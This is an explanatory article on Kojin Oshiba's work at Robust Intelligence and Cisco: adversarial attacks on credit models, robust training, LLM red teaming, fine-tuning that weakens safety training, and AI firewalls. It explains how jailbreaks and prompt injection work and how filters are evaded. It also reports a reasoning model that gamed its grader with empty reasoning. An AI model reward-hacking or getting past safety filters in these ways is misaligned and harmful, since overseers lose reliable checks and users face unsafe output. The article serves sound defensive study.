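# Kojin Oshiba on testing AI models, AI firewalls and managing AI risk in companies

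## Kojin Oshiba, Robust Intelligence and the sale to Cisco

Kojin Oshiba (born 1995) is a Japanese entrepreneur. In 2019, he and the Harvard computer scientist Yaron Singer co-founded Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco company that tests and protects AI models. Oshiba argues that AI models fail when their inputs change slightly, and that companies that rely on them should expect this. He proposes using software to test models automatically before and after they go into use, and to filter their inputs and outputs while they run. The networking company Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Oshiba went to work for Cisco.

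Most of the company's recorded history comes from people with a stake in it. The fullest account is Warner's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, an undated profile on the website of Sequoia Capital, the company's first investor. Warner interviewed both founders and tells a success story, so the profile's several embarrassing details are probably more reliable than its praise.

### From Harvard to a company

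Oshiba grew up in Tokyo, apart from three years in Montreal, and entered Harvard in 2014. He first studied social philosophy. In a January 2023 interview with Weekly BCN, a Japanese trade paper, he credited the economist Yusuke Narita with persuading him that changing society requires data more than theory. He graduated in computer science and statistics in 2019.

As an undergraduate, Oshiba got special permission to take Singer's graduate seminar. He caught Singer's attention by leading a workshop on TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, and the two began writing papers together. The online bibliography *Kojin Oshiba* lists a 2018 study of financial-risk models among his early work.

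Singer came to the subject through BIDWAVE, a company he had started as a doctoral student at Berkeley. It used machine learning to work out what to pay people for posting advertisements on social media, and it kept producing wrong answers. He explains the problem using Google Maps as an example. A model predicts how long each stretch of road will take, and a routing algorithm then picks the fastest path as though those predictions were measurements, so the route can be wrong even if the algorithm is flawless. Robust Intelligence set out to sell protection against attackers, but found that customers worried more about ordinary errors like these, which happen without any attack.

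Oshiba put it more loosely, telling Warner that AI systems are "glorified algorithms", so looking for the limits of algorithms is looking for the limits of AI. This skips a step, because a theorist can often prove where an algorithm fails by reading its instructions, whereas a trained model has no such instructions and mostly has to be tested by feeding it inputs. But that is a reason to build testing software, so the conclusion still holds.

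He had wanted a research career. He told Weekly BCN that around 2018 people saw AI as a "magic box" that could do anything, while he kept finding risks in his own research. He came to believe that companies would soon have to face those risks and that publishing about them wouldn't be enough. Just before graduating, he chose the company over research. The decision sounds less deliberate in his account to Warner, in which Singer called him into his office and asked, and he said yes before hearing any details.

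### The basic terms

A predictive model outputs a label, a score or a number, such as the grade of a loan or the chance that a visitor to a travel site will book a room. The company can later check the output against what the borrower or the visitor did. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind ChatGPT, generates text in reply to a prompt. Any prompt has many acceptable replies and many bad ones, so it is much harder to decide what counts as an error.

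An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. A few changed pixels in a photograph can be enough. With LLMs, attackers can work in plain language. A prompt injection is text placed in the model's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. CX Today gives the example of a malicious user who coerces a company's customer-service bot into misbehaving. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find the weak points before a real attacker does. In algorithmic red teaming, software generates many hostile inputs and records where the model fails.

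### Three assumptions and the first customers

Singer and Oshiba started from three assumptions, which Warner calls axioms: AI would keep growing exponentially, nobody could grow it responsibly without a way to secure it, and a market for AI security worth billions of dollars would therefore appear.

The market doesn't follow from the other two. Companies often put off doing the responsible thing, and they pay for security when they expect to suffer the damage themselves. For its first year and a half, Robust Intelligence was selling something that was responsible to use but that companies didn't yet feel they had to buy.

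Late in 2019 Singer built a pilot for JPMorgan Chase that exposed weaknesses in the bank's predictive models. The bank turned him down anyway, because one of its engineers concluded that it did not currently need such a product. Bill Coughran, the Sequoia partner who became the first investor, then introduced Singer to the bank's head of AI and quantum security. In February 2020, a month before the pandemic arrived, this executive told Singer that he would have a budget in six months.

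Robust Intelligence made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, after a cold message on LinkedIn. Expedia's vice-president of data science employed many researchers with doctorates who were weak at writing code, and he hoped the product would catch faults in their models. Quality control perhaps appealed to him more than security did. The product did not exist yet, and the founders had shown him a mock-up made in Figma, a design tool. "Shit, now we have to make this work," Oshiba remembers thinking. Expedia had supplied enough sample data to try out the technology but not enough to get it working at scale, and the founders hoped the lawyers would be slow with the contract, to give them more time.

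Three months before the delivery date, seven of the twelve staff quit, discouraged that a year and a half of work had brought in only one customer. Singer and Oshiba considered returning the investors' money, but kept going with five people and delivered on time. JPMorgan Chase came back, followed by Deloitte, the software company Intuit and the US government.

AI grew fast, but its growth nearly put Robust Intelligence out of business. For some months customers wanted a product for LLMs, which the company hadn't built yet, whereas the founders had assumed that more AI would mean more demand for what they already made. In January 2023 a large consulting firm was about to sign a seven-figure contract when its chief executive came home from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where everyone had been talking about LLMs. He now doubted that a product for predictive models was still relevant. Other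 customers put their spending on hold too, and Oshiba led a team of two engineers that had six weeks to build a version for LLMs.

The assumption about responsible growth is a judgement about how companies ought to behave, so sales records can't test it. The customer list and the later sale to Cisco are evidence of a market, but they come from only one company, which survived. The seven people who left had looked at the same order book and drawn the opposite conclusion, which was not unreasonable at the time.

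### From outside attackers to inside mistakes

The company had already changed direction once before LLMs forced it to rebuild. Oshiba described that first change to Weekly BCN as the turning point of the business. He and Singer had expected to sell protection for AI models against outsiders, but an early customer asked for a way to monitor risks from inside the company as well. Oshiba found that executives at companies using AI worried more about mistakes by their own engineers and data scientists than about attackers. The company moved to managing risk over the whole life of a model, including development, with one platform that could handle most common types of image and language models.

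Oshiba doesn't name the customer. It may have been Expedia, whose vice-president wanted quality control, but that is a guess. The change probably came early. An undated podcast interview with Oshiba covers the "operational risks of AI", according to its description on Podchaser, which calls Robust Intelligence a $14 million start-up. The company had announced $44 million in funding by 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*, so the interview most likely dates from 2021 or before.

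Oshiba based his claim about what executives fear on his own conversations with customers, and he was selling a platform that addressed this fear. The claim is still plausible. A security product is worth buying only if somebody wants to attack the model, and in 2020 few companies could identify anyone who did. But any company's engineers can cause damage by mistake, for example by training a model on last year's prices or changing a column from dollars to yen without telling anyone.

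The wider scope weakens the link to the founders' research. An adversarial example is a worst case, because someone has searched for the small change that does the most harm. An engineer's mistake isn't designed to do harm, and it may be large. A model that withstands careful attacks can still fail on a column in the wrong currency, and coping with messy data doesn't protect it from attackers, so a company that promises to cover both has to test for both.

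### The sale

Cisco had held a stake in Robust Intelligence for about two years when it announced on 26 August 2024 that it intended to buy the rest. It did not disclose the price (SiliconANGLE, 2024; SecurityWeek). Warner puts it at $400 million and adds that Singer had received three other offers. Sequoia was one of the sellers, so it was in a position to know the price, but it also had reason to publicise a good one. Robust Intelligence had raised $60 million in all, according to Gold House's short biography, *Kojin Oshiba*. If both numbers are right, Cisco paid between six and seven times what investors had put in.

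Sources disagree about when the deal closed. Cisco's original announcement, *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024), has an update dated 24 September 2024 saying that the acquisition is complete. A later Cisco product page and SVJP's biography *Kojin Oshiba* both give October, but the dated update is better evidence.

Singer told Warner he sold the company because LLMs were spreading faster than it could grow, and he needed a larger partner to have the influence he wanted. "Cisco runs the internet," he said, and he imagined every AI application on it running behind a Robust Intelligence filter. Cisco had reason to buy because it could build the checks into network equipment that its customers already owned and that already carried their AI traffic.

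Cisco bought the company as a security business. The announcement includes a promise of protection from development to production, but the threats it lists are prompt injection, data poisoning (tampering with the data from which a model learns), jailbreaking and "unintentional model outcomes". The last item covers the in-house mistakes that Oshiba had described as the turning point of the business.

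### Foundation AI and Oshiba's post at Cisco

Cisco places Robust Intelligence at the core of AI Defense and Foundation AI. AI Defense is a product that continues Robust Intelligence's old business of protecting customers' AI applications. Foundation AI is an organisation inside Cisco that trains models to help people with other cybersecurity work, rather than defending the models themselves. Oshiba's published work since the sale is all on AI for cybersecurity. He is a co-author of three technical reports on one family of security language models.

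Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues described the base model in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* in April 2025. They started from Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, and trained it further on security text. Their crawler collected over 4 tebibytes of raw web data. They filtered this for relevance, first with a list of about 800 keywords and then with a small classifier, and removed duplicates and personal details. This left about 0.6% of the data, or some 5 billion tokens (word fragments). The table gives the scores, in per cent correct, on four security benchmarks.

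| Model | Tracing a vulnerability to its type of weakness | Threat-intelligence questions | CyberMetric | SecBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (starting point) | 63.0 | 62.3 | 84.8 | 73.5 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B (Cisco) | 72.0 | 66.2 | 84.8 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 70.9 | 67.8 | 91.8 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.9 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

The extra training produced a large gain on one task, a modest gain on another and no gain on the two broader tests of security knowledge. On the first task, the small model matched one almost nine times its size (the one-point lead is within the margin of error). The small model also lost 2.4 points on a test of general knowledge.

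In August 2025, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues added a version that can hold a conversation and follow instructions, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. They also searched public training sets for leaked benchmark questions. One set, Primus-Reasoning, overlapped with at least three-quarters of the questions in the vulnerability task, which is a good reason to distrust high scores from any model trained on that set.

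The reasoning version followed in January 2026, and the report on it shows how an automatic test can go wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* how they trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and rewarded it when a program marked the final answer correct. Because the program did not check the reasoning, the model learned to give correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, in some cases a single word, until the team added a penalty for it. The team, which includes both founders of Robust Intelligence, also reports that the finished model performs well on safety when it runs with suitable system prompts and guardrails, in effect recommending an outside filter for its own model.

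It is hard to tell how much of this is Oshiba's work. His name comes third or fourth from the end of each author list, close to Singer's, and in this field the end of the list usually goes to senior people who direct a project. Cisco has since put a later version of the chat model into its Identity Intelligence product, according to Cisco's *Foundation-sec-8B-Reasoning*. The Japanese telecoms company SoftBank uses the same version to sort security alerts, according to Cisco's *Huaibo Zhao*, a staff researcher's blog page.

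His exact post in late 2026 is unclear. Gold House and SVJP both write in undated biographies that he "now leads its AI organization", meaning Cisco's. The Org's *Kojin Oshiba*, a third-party directory entry, lists him as Director of Engineering, AI, since September 2024. Constellation Research's *Yaron Singer* lists Singer as Vice President of Engineering for AI, which normally ranks above a director. Oshiba probably runs, or ran, part of Cisco's AI engineering under Singer, and the biographies probably overstate his role.

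The January 2026 report is the latest dated evidence that Oshiba was at Cisco. In July 2026 Foundation AI released a set of much smaller models that search a code repository for the files containing a vulnerability. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes these models, and neither Oshiba nor Singer is among its eleven authors. This is weak evidence that either of them has left, because people can be absent from an author list for many reasons.

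## How small changes break models, and how to test for it

In *AI security 2024*, an August 2024 interview with Help Net Security, Oshiba said his research at Harvard had proved that tiny changes in data can have a huge effect on a model's output. The main evidence is a study of loan grading that he wrote as an undergraduate with Singer and two others, and it supports a narrower claim.

### Loan grades

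In *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (2018), Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues used 421,095 applications made in 2015 to LendingClub, an online marketplace for personal loans. LendingClub gave each application a grade from A to G, and the grade set the interest rate, from 5–8% for an A to 25–29% for a G. Moving by one grade could change the rate by two to five percentage points, or $200 to $500 a year on each $10,000 owed, so applicants had a reason to give slightly false information.

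The team had no access to LendingClub's own grading model, so it trained a neural network to predict the grades. The network used 50 facts about each application, including 44 continuous numbers such as the applicant's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the applicant's income. The network matched LendingClub's grade on 94.46% of applications it had not seen before. The team then altered the 44 numbers, and an average change of 1.3% per number was enough to make the network misgrade 95% of the applications.

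Rounding explains part of this. Suppose an applicant earns $61,500 and wants to borrow $10,000, which makes the loan 16.26% of her income. If she rounds her income up to $62,000, the ratio drops to 16.13%. A model that separates two grades at 16.2% will then give her the better grade. Sarkar and colleagues tried an attack that required no knowledge of the network's inner workings and changed only this ratio, and it still changed many grades. Changing a second number too worked significantly better.

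But rounding only helps applicants who are already close to a line, and 95% of them can't be. Most of the effect probably comes from many small changes adding up. If all 44 numbers contribute equally to a score and each changes by the same small amount in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 6.6 times the effect of one change (the square root of 44). If every change goes in the harmful direction, the score moves by 44 times the effect of one change. An attacker who can see inside the model can calculate the harmful directions, but a careless clerk will almost never get them all by chance. The 1.3% figure therefore describes a deliberate attack and is poor evidence about the ordinary mistakes that worried Oshiba's customers.

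The 95% also includes changes that no applicant would want. In the example the team printed, changes of up to 4% in three numbers lower the grade from A to B. Some of the 44 numbers, such as the credit score, don't come from the applicant.

The biggest limitation is that the team attacked its own network, not LendingClub's model. Two models can agree on 94% of honest applications, yet a small change that flips one model's decision may not flip the other's. Attacks on one model often work on another, so LendingClub's model may well have had a similar weakness, but the study can't establish whether it did or how serious the weakness was.

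### Training for the worst case

The remedy in the study is robust training, which means training the model on altered inputs so that it still answers correctly on them. A network that trains on one kind of alteration remains open to others. The team therefore used an algorithm that Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), including Singer, had set out in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*. The algorithm treats training as a game in which one player chooses a model and the other chooses the kind of alteration that hurts it most. It works as follows:

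1. List the kinds of input that the model has to handle. The loan study had six: five methods of altering an application, plus the unaltered applications.
2. Give every kind equal weight, and train a network on a mixture in those proportions.
3. Measure the network's loss, a number for how wrong its answers are, on each kind.
4. Give more weight to the kinds with the highest losses, and train another network on the new mixture.
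5. Repeat for T rounds, then average the predictions of all T networks.

The weight of each kind in a new round is proportional to

exp(η × the sum of its losses in all earlier rounds), with η = √(log(m) / 2T),

where m is the number of kinds and log is the natural logarithm. With six kinds and ten rounds, η is about 0.30. If the first network has a loss of 0.9 on one kind and 0.2 on another, the harder kind gets about 23% more weight in the second round. The losses accumulate, so a kind that stays hard keeps gaining weight.

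Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how badly the averaged model can do on its worst kind:

worst loss ≤ α × (the lowest worst-case loss any single network could achieve) + √(2 log(m) / T).

The factor α measures how far each round of training falls short of the best possible result, and equals 1 if training is perfect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee a value of α for neural networks, so they assume that ordinary training does well enough.

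The second term shrinks slowly as T grows. For m = 6 and T = 10, it is √(2 × 1.792 / 10), or about 0.60. The theorem applies to losses between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.60 covers more than half the range and makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes 359 rounds (2 × 1.792 / 0.01, rounded up), and each round means training another network. Adding more kinds of alteration increases the number of rounds comparatively little, because m appears only inside a logarithm. Doubling the kinds to twelve would raise the number of rounds from 359 to 497.

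The better argument for the method is that it worked in the team's experiment. After ten rounds, accuracy on whichever kind of alteration the model handled worst rose from 50% to 70%, and the loss fell from 1.0 to 0.6. The team's baseline was training on the same kinds in fixed, equal shares, so the improvement came from changing the weights. Even so, the improved model misgraded three in ten applications under the worst kind of alteration, while the original network had misgraded about one in eighteen unaltered ones.

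### Alterations the model has not met

The guarantee covers only the kinds of alteration on the list, and a dishonest applicant could make others. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used 396,030 LendingClub loans to measure how much this matters. Their models predicted whether a borrower would repay, and their attacks changed only details that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, card balances and the purpose of the loan.

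The table gives results for their neural network. Each score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default, so guessing would score 0.5. Calculated changes shift the inputs in a harmful direction, found using the model's own mathematics. Crude changes push some values to their extremes.

| Training data | Tested on unaltered loans | Tested on calculated changes | Tested on crude changes |
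|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans only | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.855 |
| With calculated changes | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.852 |
| With crude changes | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.873 |
| With a mixture of attacks | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.867 |

Training on only calculated changes or only crude ones gave no protection against the other kind. Training on a mixture helped against both, but since both were in the training, that result is not evidence about kinds of attack that were not.

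The 0.952 is suspicious because the model did better on tampered applications than on untampered ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifted the numbers by a fixed amount, which the model learned to recognise. It became good at detecting one style of tampering, which is much less useful than withstanding tampering in general.

With no defence, the score fell only from 0.901 to 0.873, a much smaller drop than the 2018 result would suggest. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, found much worse damage on LendingClub data, even though they too limited the attack to details a borrower can influence. A neural network's score for picking out defaults fell from 0.308 to 0.105, below the roughly 0.20 that guessing would earn. They also let borrowers change the size and length of the loan, which may explain the larger drop. Robust training brought the score back to 0.316,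 but only against the attack method used to create the training examples.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) reports that an attack lowered a credit model's ranking score from 0.735 to 0.658 and that robust training raised it to 0.666. That is about a tenth of the loss, although Baviskar claims that a substantial part was recovered. The test again used the kind of attack used in training. The paper is also a weak source, with a placeholder in its list of references. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, had more success with written loan descriptions. Rewording a description without changing its meaning could substantially alter the model's output, and robust training reduced the problem without making the model less accurate.

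Oshiba also helped to show that the weakness extends beyond loans. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020), he, Singer and four coauthors fooled commercial software that most major US banks use to read checks. They also proved that some simple classifiers of black-and-white images can withstand even large changes, so fragility isn't inevitable, though it is common in the models that companies use.

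### Oshiba's testing routine

By 2024 Oshiba was mostly describing tests for LLMs. He told Help Net Security that companies almost always get these models from someone else, so his routine starts with scanning the model files. Anyone can download a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, and some file formats can carry instructions that run on the user's computer when it opens the file. Such a file can do damage even if the model works perfectly.

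The next step is static testing, which examines the model and its data for poisoned training data or a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misbehave in response to a particular trigger. Dynamic testing runs the model in many different situations to see how it responds. This includes algorithmic red teaming, in which software can try a much larger and more varied set of attacks than people could by hand. The results may determine whether the company builds on the model. Oshiba wants testing to continue for as long as the model is in use, alongside a filter on its inputs and outputs.

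Static testing is probably the weakest part of this. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, a trained model has no readable instructions to search, and a company that downloads a model often can't inspect the data behind it. Static tests should work best on already catalogued forms of tampering.

Dynamic testing is also harder for an LLM than for a loan model. Sarkar and colleagues could measure how much they had changed each application, but there is no comparable measure for changes to a prompt.

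### What fine-tuning does to safety training

Oshiba's reason for repeating the tests was that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. His company, Robust Intelligence, had announced evidence for this on 28 May 2024 in a press release, *Fine Tuning Breaks Model Alignment and Introduces New Vulnerabilities*, which quotes Singer but not Oshiba. Cisco's *Fine Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment*, by the engineer Blaine Nelson, gives a fuller account.

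The team compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with three versions that Microsoft researchers had fine-tuned for biomedicine, finance and law. It picked Llama-2-7B because the company's earlier research on automated jailbreaking had found the model well defended. The team gave each model 250 jailbreak prompts from a published collection. Human judges scored every reply from 0 to 4 on whether the model had understood the prompt, whether it had complied, and how harmful the reply was.

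The average compliance score was 0.54 for the original model and 1.66 to 1.73 for the fine-tuned ones. Harmfulness rose from 0.10 to between 1.05 and 1.10. The fine-tuned models scored slightly lower than the original on understanding the prompts, so better comprehension doesn't explain their higher compliance.

The original model scored above 1 for harmfulness on 1.6% of its replies, and the fine-tuned models on 26.4% to 27.6%. Robust Intelligence announced this as "over 22 times more likely", but 22 is the ratio of the odds. The share of harmful replies was about 17 times as high. Both ratios are imprecise because the original model gave only four harmful replies out of 250, and with eight they would have been roughly half as large. The increase from four harmful replies to at least 66 is still much too big to be due to chance.

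The company was selling repeated testing and had studied only one small model and three variants made by the same method, but other researchers have found the same thing. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, the share of harmful requests that models firmly refused fell on average from 42.6% to single digits after fine-tuning for a specialised field. The damage was worst when the training data included personal information. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety scores varied surprisingly even after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup, so a single before-and-after comparison can mislead.

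Cisco says it doesn't fully understand the cause. It guesses that safety training makes harmful replies less likely without removing the model's ability to produce them, so further training can make them likely again. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) investigated a possible explanation, the similarity between the fine-tuning data and the data used for safety training. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume that its model is still safe just because the new data looked harmless, so it has to run the tests again, as Oshiba recommends.

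### How Cisco tests models now

In March 2026, Cisco announced a self-service edition of AI Defense that tests a model by attacking it over several turns of conversation. It connects to the software developers use to build and release code, so a team can automate the tests to run after every change.

Cisco's AI Defense offers two forms of red teaming, which Chang and Varakantam (2026) describe in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*. Standard red teaming tests for weaknesses that almost any AI application might have, such as prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data, and finishes in minutes. Chang and Varakantam, who write for Cisco, concede that it can't fully cover the risks specific to one organisation's application. Cisco sells adaptive red teaming for those risks. The customer describes in plain language what to test for, and the software analyses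 the application, designs attacks for it and adjusts them based on its replies.

On 9 November 2026 Cisco announced that it would use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to plan and write these adaptive attacks. Customers will set the target and the goal but won't have open access to the model. Cisco will allow tests only on targets the customer is authorized to test, and will link each test to a named person. It plans to start with selected customers and has given no firm release date (EconoTimes, *Cisco and IBM Plan Distinct Cybersecurity Uses for Claude Mythos*, 2026). DJ Sampath, who runs Cisco's AI software group, told Narcisi that testers need to understand each use of a model deeply to find its gaps (*Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*, 2026).

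He was promoting a product, but Zeng and colleagues' loan experiment supports him. The monthly payment on a loan follows from its size, interest rate and length. An attack that changes these numbers separately produces inconsistent applications, which a lender can reject before they reach the model. When Zeng and colleagues ran such an attack and threw out the invalid applications, an average of 3.7 successes remained. They then had the attack recalculate the payment after every step and change only what a borrower could influence. It succeeded 2,832.3 times on average, against the same model with the same limit on the size of changes. A lender that ran only the first test might have concluded that its model was safe.

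One failure proves that a model can fail, and the company can usually reproduce it and work on a fix. A test that finds no failures proves much less. If a company tries 250 randomly chosen prompts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at the 95% confidence level), or 12,000 bad replies in a million. That estimate holds only if future prompts resemble the ones in the test, and attackers will look for different ones.

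## The AI firewall: how it works and how well it protects

Testing before release catches only some of a model's failures. For the rest, Oshiba recommends an AI firewall, a filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs while the model is in use and blocks the unsafe ones. Vendors also call it a guardrail. In his 2024 interview with Help Net Security, he compared it to a web application firewall (WAF), which screens the traffic to a website and blocks requests that look like attacks.

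### How far the web comparison goes

Both kinds of firewall sit between the public and a piece of software, so the comparison is accurate on that point. The owner can update either one without changing the software behind it.

The comparison with a web firewall works less well for what the filter has to recognise. In *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*, Molteni gives the example of a bank's website, which accepts a short list of operations that the bank can control, such as showing a balance or making a transfer. An LLM accepts any sentence and may answer the same one differently each time. Many web attacks also follow the fixed syntax of a programming language, whereas a hostile prompt is written in ordinary language and can look like a customer's question.

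The comparison is weakest on what a company can do besides filtering. In SQL injection, a classic web attack, someone types database commands into a form and a carelessly built site runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that an LLM has no such separation. It receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's text as one stream of tokens, and predicts the next token. David C thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection.

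A web application firewall (WAF) adds protection to a website whose developers can also fix the code. The owner of an LLM can't fix the model in the same way and so depends more on the AI firewall, even though attacks on an LLM are harder to recognise. Oshiba's comparison of AI firewalls to WAFs is a fair description of the product, but it would give a security manager too much confidence in it.

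### One request, from prompt to answer

If a customer types a question into an insurer's chatbot, the application first sends the prompt to the firewall, where detectors score it. In Molteni's design, scores run from 1 (most likely a prompt injection) to 99, and the detectors also tag the prompt by topic. Robust Intelligence's version looked for prompt injection, personal data and attempts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions, according to Datadog's *Robust Intelligence AI Firewall*.

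The firewall then applies the insurer's rule, which might block every prompt that scores below 20, or only those that also seem to come from an automated program. If the prompt passes, the model writes an answer, and the firewall scans it for false information, sensitive data and harmful content before the customer sees it.

Some of these checks are much harder than others. A filter can recognise a credit card number by its format, but a false statement about an insurance policy looks like a true one, so the filter can catch it only by comparing it with the policy.

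Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, which complicates the last step. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from the AI company Anthropic that updates its score after every token and can stop an answer halfway through. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, which made one attacker seem to have beaten the filter completely.

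### Oshiba's two demands

Oshiba wants the firewall to work with any model, and he wants current threat research to inform it.

The first demand suits companies that get their LLMs from someone else and may change supplier. It has since become a standard selling point, which Akamai advertises for its *Firewall for AI* and Cloudflare for its *AI Security for Apps*. But a filter that works with any model can't rely on access to a model's internal activity. Anthropic can read this activity in its own models, and using it to spot suspicious requests has turned out to take very little compute.

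To meet the second demand, Robust Intelligence used algorithmic red teaming and a feed of attacks from open and closed sources to generate examples for updating its detectors. Cisco (2026) describes a similar process of collecting intelligence automatically, deciding which threats matter most, writing detections and generating data, and then deploying the result to AI Defense. Such updates should work best against attacks that somebody has already seen or that the software can invent, so other new techniques may get through at first.

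The company also claimed that test results could configure the filter for each model. Robust Intelligence's *Tabular AI Firewall Realtime* explains that in the early product, a test run produced a file of rules. For each rule, the file recorded which columns of data it covered, how much the fault was likely to hurt the model's performance, and what the firewall should do about it.

For LLMs, Robust Intelligence promised custom-fit guardrails "with a click" to customers who had run its tests. Cisco now says AI Defense tests for more than 200 threat subcategories and then generates guardrails for the specific model. This is plausible but harder to do well than with tabular data, where a fault belongs to a particular column, because one successful jailbreak doesn't reveal which other prompts would also work. Robust Intelligence's *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall* promotes the tailored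 version as better than the standard one but gives no figures for the difference.

### From bad data to hostile prompts

The firewall began as software that wraps around a model to stop it from making mistakes, which is how Robust Intelligence described it when announcing a $30 million funding round. The company gave the example of fraud-detection models that produced entirely different results depending on whether one text field was capitalised. The data came from several sources with slightly different formats, and nobody had tampered with it.

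That early firewall checked each data point before it reached the model. It could flag a strange one, block it or replace the suspect value with an estimate, according to Robust Intelligence's *RIME and machine learning*. At Expedia, Warner writes, the firewall had to analyse how accurate the models' predictions were and test the models for vulnerabilities.

Little of this applied to chatbots, because a prompt has no columns and no normal range of values. Oshiba's two-engineer team built the LLM prototype in 2023. The company then released a new version every six weeks, each with more test cases and protections, and within six months everyone there was working on the product. Its first paying customer was a Fortune 100 company that Singer met at a Cisco conference. Warner writes that this customer's pilot exposed major vulnerabilities and led the team to notice that fine-tuning was creating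 new ones.

Robust Intelligence calls its product the "industry's first AI Firewall", and Cisco repeats the claim. Robust Intelligence was using the name by 2021, well before most rivals had a product, but its firewall then checked data for predictive models. Cloudflare later announced Firewall for AI, which it has since renamed AI Security for Apps, and Akamai now sells a product called Firewall for AI. In *Introducing AI Firewall*, homanp claims that another vendor's product is the world's first.

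### Why most alarms can be false

A filter can be very accurate even when most of the prompts it blocks are harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot receives one million prompts, of which 0.1% are hostile. Its filter blocks 99% of the hostile prompts and 1% of the harmless ones, which is its false-positive rate. The filter would then block 990 hostile prompts and 9,990 harmless ones.

If an AI firewall screens one million prompts, 1,000 of which are attacks, and it detects 99% of attacks but also blocks 1% of harmless prompts, it catches 990 attacks and misses 10. It also blocks 9,990 harmless prompts, so only 990 of its 10,980 alarms, about 9%, are for actual attacks. Perfect detection would barely change that share, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about half.

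Ten misses in a million sounds negligible, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. A filter will probably block the same prompt twice, so an attacker who just repeats a prompt succeeds less often than if each attempt were independent. An attacker who learns from each block succeeds more often, unless the company notices and closes the account.

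### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these filters on examples that an LLM writes from plain-language rules about what to allow and forbid. The filters are meant to block only help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Sharma and colleagues report that a model with these filters refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without them. The filters increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. People also spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version, for rewards of up to $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most forbidden questions. But that version refused many more harmless requests, so this result doesn't show how well the later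 version would resist the same attacks.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the success rate of jailbreaks against the first filters at 4.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. One success is enough to get a customer's medical record, but someone building a weapon needs many correct and detailed answers, which is why Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

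*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new filter with two main changes. It judges an answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own. It also works in two stages. A simple calculation on the model's internal activity screens everything, and a classifier that needs more computing power runs only when the first check finds something suspicious. A false alarm in the first stage therefore uses some computing time, but the user never notices.

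The new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and increased computation by about 1%. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. The drop in refusals and computation is large, but the gain in strength is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on their version of the older design. At that rate, testers would find between three and four in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

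Determined experts have still got past filters of this kind. Defenders reply that a filter is one layer among several. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. This is a good argument if the layers fail on different prompts. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks will together miss 0.01% if their failures are independent, but still 1% if they miss the same ones. Anthropic found that its two kinds of check pick up partly different signals, so its second layer adds some protection. David C advises buyers to look for vendors who understand how their products reduce the risk, and to beware of any who claim to "stop" prompt injection.

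### Cisco AI Defense under test

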